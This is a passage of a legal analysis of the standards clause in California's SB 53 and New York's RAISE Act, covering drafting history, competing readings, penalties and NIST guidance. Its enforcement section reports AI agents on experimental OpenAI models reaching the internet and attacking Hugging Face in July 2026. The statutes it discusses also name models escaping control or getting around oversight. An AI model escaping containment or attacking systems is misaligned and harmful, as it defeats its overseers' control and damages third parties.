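# How California and New York require frontier AI frameworks to incorporate national and international standards

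## The standards requirement in California and New York law

California and New York require the largest AI developers to publish a document setting out how they manage the risk of catastrophe from their most powerful models. Both states call this document a frontier AI framework and list ten things it must cover. California's list, in the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), begins with "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices" into the framework. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lists the same item first, in the same words.

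California's law is usually called SB 53, after its bill number, and New York's is usually called by its acronym, the RAISE Act. Both contain a standards clause, the only one of the ten items that refers to documents written by someone other than the developer. The clause does not name any specific documents. A developer might use a publication from the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an international standard on managing AI, or the code of practice that accompanies the European Union's AI Act. Neither statute specifies which of these count or how much a developer must use them.

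### Who must comply, and when

The duty applies to a "large frontier developer", which is a developer that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with its affiliates, had over $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. The operations count includes the original training run and later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A developer that meets the compute threshold but has less revenue must publish a short report on each new model. It does not have to publish a framework, so the standards clause does not apply to it.

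Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* estimates that the law covers roughly five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. The figure is plausible but uncertain, because the same passage states that no existing model meets the compute threshold. If so, the framework duty would not apply to any company.

California's law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026 (DLA Piper, *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models*, 2025), and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. Neither depends on where a company has its headquarters. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told a legislative hearing that it applies to companies doing business in California (transcript in CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2025). New York's law covers models developed, deployed or operated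 at least partly in the state, but exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities.

A large frontier developer must publish its framework, implement it, and comply with it. It must also review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change within 30 days, along with a reason. Whatever a company writes about standards in its framework therefore binds it. For example, if the framework commits the company to a particular standard's procedure for handling security incidents, and the company stops following that procedure without disclosing the change, it has violated its framework and the state attorney general can seek a civil penalty.

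### What the framework must cover

Both statutes define a frontier AI framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks." A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of the following: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or escaping the control of its developer or user. Bias, ordinary-scale fraud and copyright disputes fall outside this definition.

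The ten items, in paraphrase, are:

1. incorporating standards and best practices (the standards clause);
2. the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and how the developer assesses them;
3. the mitigations it applies in light of those assessments;
4. how it reviews assessments and mitigations before it deploys a model or relies on it heavily in-house;
5. its use of third parties to assess risks and mitigations;
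6. how it revisits the framework, and what triggers an update;
7. security for unreleased model weights, the trained numbers that make up a model;
8. how it spots and responds to critical safety incidents;
9. the internal governance that makes sure all this happens;
10. catastrophic risk from its own internal use of models, including a model that gets around oversight.

The leading companies were already doing most of this. Anthropic, for example, had its Responsible Scaling Policy. Both legislatures found that such frameworks were already an industry best practice among major developers, though not all of them reported consistently or in enough depth.

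The clause does not tie standards to any of the other nine items. Organizations have written standards for some of these items, such as security and incident response, for decades, but thresholds for dangerous AI capabilities are a much newer subject. A developer that incorporated only a well-known security standard would have something to write under item 1, even if it applied no standards to the AI-specific parts of its framework.

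### Standards, conformity assessment and certification

A standard is a document, usually agreed through a recognized body, that sets out requirements or guidance for repeated use. National standards come from a country's standards body or, in a looser sense, a government agency. International standards come from organizations with members in many countries, the best known being the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Most standards are voluntary unless a contract or law requires them.

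An AI standard may cover how a developer organizes its risk management without setting how safe any model has to be. Bicycle helmets illustrate the distinction. A product standard for helmets specifies how hard a blow the helmet must absorb and how a laboratory should test it. A management-system standard covers how the company is run, such as who is responsible for safety, how staff record complaints, and how often managers review the results, so a company can have an excellent complaints procedure and still make a bad helmet.

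Conformity assessment means checking whether a product, process or organization meets a standard. The manufacturer, a customer or an independent body can do the checking. In certification, the most formal outcome, an outside body audits the organization and states in writing that it meets the standard within a stated scope. A certificate applies only within that scope, so one for a company's cloud service may not cover the team that trains its models.

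Under the standards clause, the developer describes its practice in its own words. The clause does not require conformity assessment or certification, and the duty to describe is the same whether or not the developer is certified.

### "Approaches" and "handles"

The two states' lists match almost word for word, but their opening lines differ. California requires a framework that "describes how" the developer "approaches" each of the ten items, while New York requires one that "describes in detail" how the developer "handles" them.

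The difference in wording is small but probably matters, because an approach can be quite general. A company that writes "we monitor emerging standards and draw on them where appropriate" has described an approach, though a vague one, but would find it harder to defend that sentence as a detailed account of how it handles standards. Few companies will want to maintain two frameworks, so New York's wording is likely to set the level of detail for both states from January 2027.

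Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act defines "national standards," "international standards," "industry-consensus best practices" or "incorporating," although SB 53 defines twelve other terms and the RAISE Act sixteen, among them "deploy," "model weight" and "property." Neither law lists approved documents or provides a test for which documents qualify. The closest thing to an example is the legislatures' finding that publishing a framework is itself an industry best practice, which gives little guidance on what a framework should contain.

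### How the clause entered the two laws

SB 53's predecessor, SB 1047, was more specific on this point. It was a stricter bill, also by Wiener, that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Under the bill, developers "shall consider" guidance from NIST, the US AI Safety Institute (a body within NIST) and other reputable standard-setting organizations, according to thezvi's *Guide to SB 1047*. SB 53 uses a stronger verb, "incorporating," but names no specific organization.

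After the veto, Newsom convened a working group of experts, which released the California Report on Frontier AI Policy in June 2025. The report is the stated basis for SB 53, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* describes it as emphasizing whistleblower protections and alignment with leading safety practices. The working group's report recommends "industry-wide transparency standards" and third-party verification, so that companies can demonstrate compliance with best practices and perhaps reduce their exposure to lawsuits. This recommendation is a plausible but distant source of the clause. The working group had in mind common rules for what companies disclose, with outside checks on the disclosures, rather than each company picking standards and describing its use of them.

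The clause was not in the bill that summer. *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis dated 16 July from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, sets out the 8 July version in full. That version would have required developers to publish a "safety and security protocol" describing nine things "in specific detail," but standards were not among them. The committee then negotiated amendments that added capability thresholds and annual outside audits from 2030, but no standards item. The July bill did use the phrase "national and international standards" elsewhere, listing them among the things the Attorney General was to consider when updating the definition of a large developer. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the full text of the enacted law, which keeps the phrase in a section that gives a similar advisory task to the state's Department of Technology.

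LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records further amendments on 17 July, 2 September and 5 September. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly's floor analysis of the 2 September version, still refers to a safety and security protocol and does not mention a standards item. The 5 September version contains the frontier AI framework and the ten-item list, which begins with the standards clause. The clause was therefore most likely added on 5 September, eight days before the bill's final vote, though the floor analysis is a summary and could have left out an item already in the text.

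| Version | Document required | How the developer must describe it | Standards clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, 8 July 2025 | Safety and security protocol | "in specific detail" | No |
| SB 53, 5 September 2025, later enacted | Frontier AI framework | how it "approaches" each item | Yes |
| RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026 | Frontier AI framework | "in detail," how it "handles" each item | Yes |

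It is unclear who proposed the standards clause. At the hearing on 11 September, Wiener told the committee that the floor amendments resulted from intensive work with stakeholders, including the Governor's administration, and had "streamlined and simplified" the safety disclosures. Adam Billen of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored the bill, gave a similar account, according to the CalMatters transcript. Nobody at the hearing mentioned standards, though three business associations that still opposed the bill thanked the author for changing the level of detail the framework required. By the time the clause was added, the bill had also lost its audit requirement and no longer provided for an outside check on what developers wrote.

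The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the analysis for that hearing, states that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures." Developers only have to explain whether and how they assess, mitigate and manage catastrophic risks. The quoted sentence is almost certainly about the whole bill, which sets no minimum for how safe a developer's practices must be, and not about the standards clause in particular. The July analysis had the same sentence, with "plans" in place of "disclosures," before the clause existed. The later analysis does list the clause among the ten items, but its prose summary of what a framework must contain covers thresholds, mitigation, cybersecurity and incident response and leaves out standards.

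The line does show that adding the clause did not change the staff's view of the bill. The Senate's analysts took the same view of the final text, writing in the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) that "rather than dictating safety standards," the bill requires the largest developers to publish their protocols and reports. The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, had explained the bill the same way in July. She said developers "will be defining their own safety protocols" and would then have to follow them, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025).

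Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and his office gave the standards clause far more prominence than the legislature's analysts had. The announcement by the Governor of California (2025) summarized the framework duty as publishing how the company "has incorporated" standards and best practices, and omitted the other nine items. This wording implies that incorporation has already happened, which the statute's word "approaches" does not require. The press release can't amend the statute, but it is likely to be cited against a company that treats the clause as optional.

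New York copied the present form of its standards clause from California when it amended the RAISE Act in March 2026. The legislature had passed the act in 2025 with its own text, built around a safety and security protocol. The amendment replaced all of that text with a new article containing California's definitions, its ten items and, lightly edited, several of its findings. The legislature also assigned implementation of the law to an office within the state's Department of Financial Services, with rulemaking authority. It added "in detail" to California's list, restoring some of what California had removed from its own bill in September 2025.

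## What it means to incorporate a standard into a framework

Neither statute defines "incorporating," so a developer has to decide how close a relationship with a standard is required. Companies describe that relationship in many ways, from naming a standard to paying an auditor to check that they meet it. The table shows six, using an invented company, Northlake, and an invented incident response standard, Standard 500. Clause 7 of Standard 500 requires a company to rehearse its response plan every six months.

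| Relationship | What Northlake might write | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| Naming | "Relevant standards include Standard 500." | That the standard exists |
| Being "informed by" | "Standard 500 informed our incident-response plan." | Very little |
| Aligning | "Our incident-response plan aligns with Standard 500." | Whether the plan broadly resembles the standard |
| Mapping | "Clause 7: our security team rehearses the plan every March and September." | Each practice, against the clause beside it |
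| Committing to conform | "Every team that trains frontier models will meet all requirements of Standard 500, 2025 edition." | Every requirement, in every such team |
| Being certified | "An outside auditor certified our San Francisco security team against Standard 500 in May 2026." | The certificate and its scope |

The promises mostly get stronger further down the table, but they don't get more informative. A mapping can show that a company does not meet Clause 9, which is more useful to a reader than a certificate that shows only that an auditor was satisfied. "Aligns with" is the vaguest of the six, because a company could write it whether it meets nine requirements out of ten or only two.

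In ordinary English, to incorporate something is to make it part of a larger whole, in this case the framework. Both statutes define a framework as a set of documented protocols, so Northlake incorporates Standard 500 when some of the standard's content, such as the six-monthly rehearsal, becomes one of Northlake's protocols. Naming the standard isn't enough, and certification is much more than incorporation requires. If the framework says it is "informed by" the standard, it is unclear whether Northlake has incorporated it, because Northlake could write that after reading the standard and rejecting most of it.

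The legal term "incorporation by reference" means something different. If a state fire code requires sprinklers to meet a named edition of an engineering standard, that edition becomes part of the law for every building owner. Under the standards clause, the developer incorporates a standard into its own framework, so Northlake's choice of Standard 500 places no duty on its competitors.

The two laws come closest to incorporation by reference in their rules on incident reports. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the state's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law or guidance document on reporting, and a developer may then choose to comply by following that document. If the developer then fails to meet the document's requirements, it violates the state law. New York has a similar rule. Both legislatures therefore knew how to give an outside document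 legal force, but neither did so in the standards clause.

### Two readings of the duty

The clause can be read as a duty to describe or as a duty to incorporate. The argument for the *description reading* runs as follows:

1. The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" incorporating standards.
2. A company can approach a question by considering it and deciding against.
3. No other provision requires a developer to use any standard.
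4. So a truthful account of the developer's approach satisfies the clause, even if the answer is "we use none."

The *incorporation reading* starts from the same sentence:

1. A description of how a company approaches incorporating standards presupposes that it incorporates some.
2. The developer must publish a framework that covers "all of" the listed items, and must implement it.
3. Standards exist for at least some of what a framework covers, such as security and incident response.
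4. So the developer must incorporate something and describe how it did so.

Even the incorporation reading requires little, since "something" could be a single clause of a single standard. But the provision lists national standards, international standards *and* industry-consensus best practices, so a strict reader could insist on at least one of each.

### Testing the readings against the text

The verb "approaches" favors the description reading, and item 5 on the list helps to show why. It covers "using third parties" to assess risks. If the wording implied that a developer did everything on the list, item 5 would make outside assessment compulsory, only days after the legislature had dropped the bill's audit requirement. A separate provision requires large developers to report "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved" with each new model, and that extent could presumably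 be zero.

But the description reading fits other items poorly. Item 8 is identifying and responding to critical safety incidents, and a developer that wrote "we do not respond to them" would hardly have a protocol for managing catastrophic risk. The same verb governs all ten items, and neither reading fits all of them well.

The drafting history is also mixed. According to the July staff analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the earlier draft required developers to state "the extent to which, and how" they would use third parties, and "how, if at all" they excluded certain models. The final list has no such qualifiers. I think this is only weak evidence that the legislature removed the option of answering "not at all," because the same rewrite loosened the required level of detail throughout. The September analysis, also titled Assembly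 Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), kept the words "whether and how" in its summary of the bill.

The duty to "comply with" the framework applies only to what the framework contains, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) also points out. If a framework does not commit the developer to any standard, the duty does not require the developer to comply with one. The duty therefore does not support the incorporation reading, although it may seem to at first.

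Section 22757.14, on the Department of Technology's advisory role, refers to "widely accepted national and international standards," but the standards clause omits "widely accepted." Courts often presume that a legislature means different things by different words, so a developer can probably rely on a new or little-used standard. The omission also means that a developer can't justify an empty answer by pointing out that no AI safety standard has yet won wide acceptance.

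SB 53 must also be construed "liberally" to achieve its purposes, which supports requiring a fuller description more than it supports requiring a standard. The legislature's stated intent is "to create more transparency," and a developer that candidly says it incorporated no standards, and explains why, is being transparent. Liberal construction would help the incorporation reading if the purpose were to make developers adopt standards. New York's amended act has no such instruction, though its requirement of a description "in detail" has a similar effect.

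On balance, the description reading fits California's text better, but many published summaries suggest the other reading. Brookings says that frameworks "must show alignment" with national and international standards. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* lists alignment with recognized standards among the things a framework must outline, and Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* describes a framework that incorporates them. These summaries show how a busy reader understands the clause, but they are weak evidence of what a court would hold because they are one-line paraphrases in general overviews and offer no argument about the verb.

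Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* describes a requirement closer to "comply or explain," in which developers that do not meet the listed criteria must publicly report how they fall short.

### Four hard cases

If Northlake's framework omits standards altogether, it fails under both readings, because the description must cover every item on the list. This is also the easiest violation to prove, since the Attorney General needs only the published document. Northlake might reply that its section on model weights mentions a security standard, and that neither statute requires a separate heading for each item. That reply would be weaker in New York, where Northlake must describe in detail how it handles incorporating standards.

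Now suppose Northlake writes, "We reviewed the available standards and adopted none, because none contains a test for the weapons-related capabilities that our thresholds measure." This is the only case in which the two readings disagree. Northlake has complied under the description reading but not under the incorporation reading. Its reason is also incomplete, because it covers capability thresholds but not security or incident response, for which standards do exist. If Northlake's security team already follows one of those standards to protect model weights, the claim that Northlake adopted none is false.

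Standards bodies revise and withdraw their documents, but neither statute requires a developer to cite the current edition. If Northlake follows the 2019 edition of Standard 500 and gives the date, it has described its practice accurately, although a reader may wonder why it still uses an old edition. Under the incorporation reading, someone could also argue that a withdrawn document is no longer a standard. Leaving out the date is riskier. Readers will probably assume that Northlake means the latest edition, so a new edition with stricter requirements could put Northlake in breach of its own framework even if its practice hasn't changed. The annual review is the obvious time to check for new editions.

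In the last case, Northlake cites Standard 500 but does not follow it. An outsider comparing the framework with the statutory list may find nothing missing. Whether Northlake has broken the law depends on how it worded the framework. If it promised a rehearsal every six months and held none, it has failed to comply with its framework. If it wrote that Standard 500 "informed" its plan, it may not have broken any promise, as long as someone consulted the standard.

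### Penalties and false statements

Both states penalize a large frontier developer that fails to publish a "compliant document," fails to comply with its own framework, makes a prohibited false statement, or fails to report an incident. In California, the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Amendments had cut that maximum from $10 million, according to the September committee analysis. In New York, under the text the New York State Legislature enacted, the maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

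Only California's Attorney General can sue for the state's penalty. New York also gives this power to its Attorney General, and expressly denies private parties a right to sue under the act. Neither statute explains how to count violations, so it is unclear whether five teams each missing a rehearsal would count as one violation or five. A $1 million penalty is about 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest companies subject to the framework duty, which have just over $500 million in revenue.

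No frontier developer may make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large frontier developer also may not make one about its implementation of, or compliance with, its framework. A claim to follow Standard 500 could fall under both rules. Even a true statement can mislead. For example, if Northlake advertises a certificate without stating its scope, readers may wrongly conclude that it covers the teams that train Northlake's models.

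The rules on statements make an exception for a statement that the developer made in good faith and that "was reasonable under the circumstances." If Northlake reported that it rehearsed its plan in March, relying on a signed record from its security team that turned out to be wrong, the exception would probably protect the statement. It would not excuse the missed rehearsal, because it applies only to the rules on statements. Neither state has a good-faith exception for failing to comply with the framework, although an honest mistake might reduce the penalty.

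A developer can also withhold some of the detail that outsiders would need to check a citation. Both laws allow redactions needed to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe the redaction's character and justification, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted text for five years. A mapping to a security standard is a likely candidate for redaction, since a list of unmet requirements would help an attacker.

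### Why vague wording is tempting

Northlake's lawyers have reason to prefer a vague reference to a standard over a specific commitment. If Northlake promises in its framework to meet every requirement of Standard 500, one missed rehearsal is a violation, and a single internal calendar could prove it. If it writes only that "Standard 500 informed our incident-response plan," the Attorney General would have to show that the standard did not inform the plan, which is close to impossible if anyone at Northlake read the standard. A specific commitment is also harder to drop later, because removing it is likely to be a material modification, which Northlake must publish and justify. Northlake could leave the vague sentence in place while changing the practice behind it.

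Neither statute offers a reward to offset this. A developer that maps every clause gets neither a reduced penalty nor a presumption of compliance. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) favors mandated transparency partly because it holds developers to their safety commitments, but a developer can limit what it is held to by committing to less.

Weak detection reduces the incentive. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. A developer risks less by promising a rehearsal if nobody is likely to discover that it was missed. Whistleblowers matter most of these sources, because the employees SB 53 protects are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical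 safety incidents, and they are well placed to know whether a cited standard affects daily work.

Vagueness also creates legal risk, because a sentence with almost no content may not count as a description. This is especially so in New York, where the office that implements the act may consider requiring developers to send it their frameworks. California's expectations are still forming, and *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) lists how detailed frameworks should be as one of the choices the state faces as it begins to implement SB 53.

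A vague claim can also mislead more easily than a precise one. Readers who see "Aligned with Standard 500" may assume that Northlake meets most of the standard. They are much less likely to make that mistake if Northlake writes "We follow clause 7 but not clause 9," which also creates only one specific commitment. This narrow wording is probably the safest for an honest developer, since it avoids both overcommitting and misleading readers. But it requires the developer to publish what it does not do, and Steptoe's warning about lost goodwill among AI users applies to that admission as well as to a penalty.

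### Enforcement through December 2026

California's Attorney General does not appear to have brought any case over the standards clause, and New York's law is not yet in force. The closest test came in July 2026, when agents running on experimental OpenAI models reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-source AI. California said the attack did not meet SB 53's threshold for incident reports (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The law counts loss of control of a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury.

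Bonta opened a formal investigation anyway and served a subpoena on OpenAI in September, while continuing to monitor the wider industry's compliance with state law, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). He sued in November. The caption of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition law and a public nuisance statute, but not SB 53. Those older laws were probably attractive partly because they let the state seek court orders to change OpenAI's conduct, whereas SB 53's enforcement section provides only for civil penalties.

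The allegations still bear on how a developer should word its framework. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public by saying that it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight, and that the company "failed to comply with its own internal policies." No court has ruled on these allegations, but the assurances were general, and that did not prevent a lawsuit. If the internal policies include commitments in OpenAI's published framework, the same facts could also support a penalty under SB 53.

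The case also shows how hard it can be to learn what happens inside a company. Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* that Bonta accuses OpenAI of answering his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. An Attorney General who wanted to show that a developer ignored a standard it had cited would need the kind of internal records Bonta sought.

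Private groups have also sued under the unfair competition law. In the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four nonprofits ask a San Francisco court for an injunction against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies, and quote the companies' warnings about catastrophic risk at length. Only the Attorney General can seek penalties under SB 53, but the law preserves rights and remedies under other laws. A developer's published statements about standards could therefore become evidence in a lawsuit by someone who cannot enforce SB 53 itself.

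## National standards and the NIST documents

The standards clause lists national standards first. For an American developer, the obvious candidate is NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), which Wharton's summary of SB 53 gives as an example of a recognized standard. But NIST offers the AI RMF as voluntary guidance, so it is debatable whether it counts as a standard, let alone a national one.

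### What makes a standard national

The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private nonprofit, is the national standards body in the United States. ANSI accredits the groups that write standards and approves their documents as American National Standards if the groups followed its rules on openness and consensus. The AI RMF is not an American National Standard.

The AI RMF qualifies as a national standard in the looser sense that includes government agencies' documents, but NIST uses the word "standards" mainly for the Federal Information Processing Standards (FIPS), which federal agencies must follow.

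NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (AI RMF) is voluntary, but so are most standards. A somewhat stronger objection to counting it as a standard is that nobody outside NIST approved the text. NIST calls the process "consensus-driven, open, transparent, and collaborative" in the document, and it did publish several drafts and hold workshops, but the participants had no vote. The AI RMF also contains no requirements, so a company can't fail to meet it. Standards bodies publish guidance too, so this is a weak reason to disqualify the document, but it does mean that readers learn less when a company cites it.

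A court would probably accept the AI RMF as a national standard, since neither statute defines the term and a federal agency wrote the document for nationwide use. If a court did not, the developer could argue that the AI RMF is an industry-consensus best practice instead. The classification therefore matters mostly if the statutes are read strictly to require at least one document from each category. Even then, a developer could easily meet the requirement for a national standard with FIPS 140-3, which sets testable requirements for encryption modules. A developer that encrypts its stored model weights with a validated module has incorporated a national standard on almost any reading, though it has said very little about catastrophic risk.

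### The AI Risk Management Framework

NIST released version 1.0 of the AI RMF in January 2023 for organizations of every kind. Its four functions are Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. NIST divides each function into categories and then into subcategories, which are one-sentence outcomes an organization should achieve. *NIST AI RMF 1.0* (Saxton, 2026) counts 72 subcategories. The table paraphrases one from each function.

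| Function | What it covers | Subcategories | Example | Framework item it could support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | Policies, accountability and culture | 19 | 2.1: document who is responsible for managing AI risks | 9 (internal governance) |
| Map | The system's context and likely impacts | 18 | 1.5: determine and document the organization's risk tolerance | 2 (thresholds) |
| Measure | Testing and tracking risks | 22 | 1.3: involve independent assessors, or internal experts who did not build the system | 5 (third parties) |
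| Manage | Prioritizing risks and responding to them | 13 | 2.4: be able to deactivate a system that departs from its intended use | 8 and 10 (incidents and internal use) |

The AI RMF's subcategories often match the statutory items only loosely. For example, item 5 concerns third parties, but a developer can achieve Measure 1.3 using only its own staff. An organization may also choose which subcategories to pursue, so a developer that says it uses the AI RMF could be pursuing all 72 or only three.

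The *NIST AI RMF 1.0 × Financial Services Implementation Guide* (2026), written for banks and insurers by the vendor Data Science & Engineering Experts, says that no financial regulator has adopted the AI RMF as a rule. The guide recommends using the AI RMF to organize the controls that other rules already require. A frontier developer could similarly use it to organize its governance.

### Why it can't supply a threshold

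Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the capability thresholds in item 2 as potentially "multitiered," with several capability levels instead of one. The AI RMF contains no such levels. In it, NIST states that the framework does not prescribe risk tolerance, which is how much risk an organization is willing to bear in pursuit of its goals. Under Map 1.5, the organization determines and documents its own tolerance.

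Suppose Northlake, the invented company from the earlier examples, sets its biological weapons threshold at the point where a model gives a novice any measurable help, and a competitor sets its threshold at the point where a model could guide a novice through the whole process. The competitor would release models that Northlake would hold back, but both companies could truthfully cite Map 1.5 because each has determined and documented a risk tolerance.

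One passage of the AI RMF resembles a threshold. NIST advises organizations to safely stop developing and deploying a system when catastrophic risks are present, until they can manage those risks sufficiently. This recommendation is stronger than anything in SB 53 or the RAISE Act, neither of which tells a developer to stop. But NIST does not say how to determine whether a catastrophic risk is present or when it is sufficiently managed, so a developer that adopted the passage would still have to define the threshold.

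NIST is revising the AI RMF. The White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan called for removing the framework's references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. Those deletions would not affect the framework's use for catastrophic risk. In an April 2026 concept note, NIST also proposed a companion profile for operators of critical infrastructure, such as power grids. The profile is meant for organizations that use AI in their operations, so it will probably be of little help to a company deciding whether its new model is too dangerous to release.

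### The more specific NIST documents

The Generative AI Profile (AI 600-1), which NIST published in July 2024, applies the AI RMF to systems that produce text, images and other content. It covers twelve risks and suggests more than 200 actions, each attached to a subcategory. Two of the risks, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and on information security, overlap with the statutory definition of catastrophic risk. Most of the others, such as false output, biased output and intellectual property, fall outside it. None of the twelve covers a model escaping its developer's control. The profile could support a developer's account of its mitigations under item 3 if the developer says which actions it took.

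AI 800-1, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), comes much closer to the subject of the two laws. A "dual-use" model can serve both ordinary and dangerous purposes. TrustThink's *NIST AI 800-1 2pd Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a third-party outline, describes recommendations on threat modeling, evaluation, deployment, monitoring and disclosure. These recommendations could support items 2, 3, 4 and 8, and the guidance on model theft could support item 7. Because AI 800-1 covers misuse by people, it is less useful for item 10, which includes models that get around oversight.

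NIST does not appear to have issued a final version of its misuse-risk guidelines. It took comments on the second draft until 15 March 2025, as it announced in *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. A developer may still follow a draft but would need to give its number and date. The developer would also have a weaker case for calling the draft a national standard, because NIST has not yet settled on the text.

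The two security publications are older and better established than the AI RMF. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53, 2020) is a catalog of safeguards that organizations select and adapt. Federal agencies must use it for their own systems, so it is a stronger candidate for a national standard than the AI RMF. It could support item 7, on securing model weights, and item 8, on incidents.

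Many controls in SP 800-53 contain blanks for the organization to fill in. Under control IR-3, for example, an organization tests its incident response at a frequency it chooses. Northlake could write "every six months" or "every five years" and cite the same control. Readers therefore learn little from a citation of SP 800-53 unless the developer also states which controls it selected and how it filled in the blanks.

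SP 800-171 is a shorter set of security requirements, which NIST derived largely from SP 800-53. It protects the confidentiality of sensitive government information held by contractors and other outside organizations. Model weights are not usually government information, so a developer would apply the document by choice. It still suits model weights well, because theft of weights is a loss of confidentiality. NIST writes the provisions as requirements and publishes a companion guide for assessing them, so an outsider with access could check each one. The edition matters because Revision 2 has 110 requirements and Revision 3, from May 2024, has 97.

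By January 2026 NIST was also preparing versions of the SP 800-53 controls for AI systems. Crowell & Moring's *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* explains that these "control overlays" complement a draft profile on AI and cybersecurity. The overlays may eventually save developers some of the work of deciding how general security controls apply to model weights.

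### New guidance from CAISI

The part of NIST that deals most directly with frontier models has had three names. The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence," while leaving existing legal definitions unchanged, as Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?*. CAISI is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The AI RMF kept its old name on NIST's *Super intelligence* page the day after the order, but new drafts have "SI" in their titles and are numbered in a new series, SP 2400.

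The center's 2026 drafts concern measurement, which the AI RMF mostly leaves open. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces AI 800-2, which covers the validity, transparency and reproducibility of automated tests. *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announces a draft on uplift, or how much more a person can do with a model than without it. This draft may become the most useful NIST document for item 2, because uplift is close to what the laws mean by expert-level help with a weapon. However, even a good method of measuring uplift would not determine how much is too much.

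Another draft, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin et al., 2026), updates NIST's vocabulary of attacks on AI systems and is intended to inform other standards and practice guides. A developer could use its terms to make security claims clearer, but adopting them would not prevent attacks.

The table gives the position in December 2026.

| Document | Items it could best support | Status |
|---|---|---|
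| AI RMF 1.0 | 9 | Final since January 2023; NIST is revising it |
| Generative AI Profile (AI 600-1) | 3 | Final since July 2024 |
| Misuse risk (AI 800-1) | 2, 3, 4, 7, 8 | Second draft, January 2025; no final version apparent |
| Automated benchmarks (AI 800-2) | 2 | Draft; comments closed in March 2026 |
| Evaluating uplift (SP 2400-801) | 2 | First draft, November 2026; comments open until 22 February |
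| Attack vocabulary (SP 2400-102) | 7, 8 | First draft, November 2026; comments open until 18 December |
| Security controls (SP 800-53) | 7, 8 | Final; Revision 5 dates from 2020 |
| Protecting sensitive information (SP 800-171) | 7 | Final; Revision 3 dates from 2024 |

The older documents in the table are mostly final, and they cover governance and ordinary security. NIST's work on dangerous capabilities is still in draft. A developer that relied only on final NIST publications could fully describe how it protects its model weights but would have almost nothing to cite for its thresholds.

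Federal testing arrangements don't fill this gap. CAISI has agreements to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI before release, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. These agreements are relevant to item 5, on third parties, but an agreement to test one company's models is not a standard. In August 2026 the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing frontier models, but it had not published the framework by 10 September, as CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A developer could truthfully say it follows an unpublished framework, but the public could not tell what the claim meant.

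### One subcategory, cited two ways

Under Manage 2.4, an organization should have and apply mechanisms to override, disengage or deactivate an AI system whose performance or results are inconsistent with its intended use. It should also assign responsibilities that the people involved understand.

A bare citation from Northlake might read:

> Northlake's shutdown procedures align with the NIST AI Risk Management Framework, including Manage 2.4.

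A checkable account would be longer:

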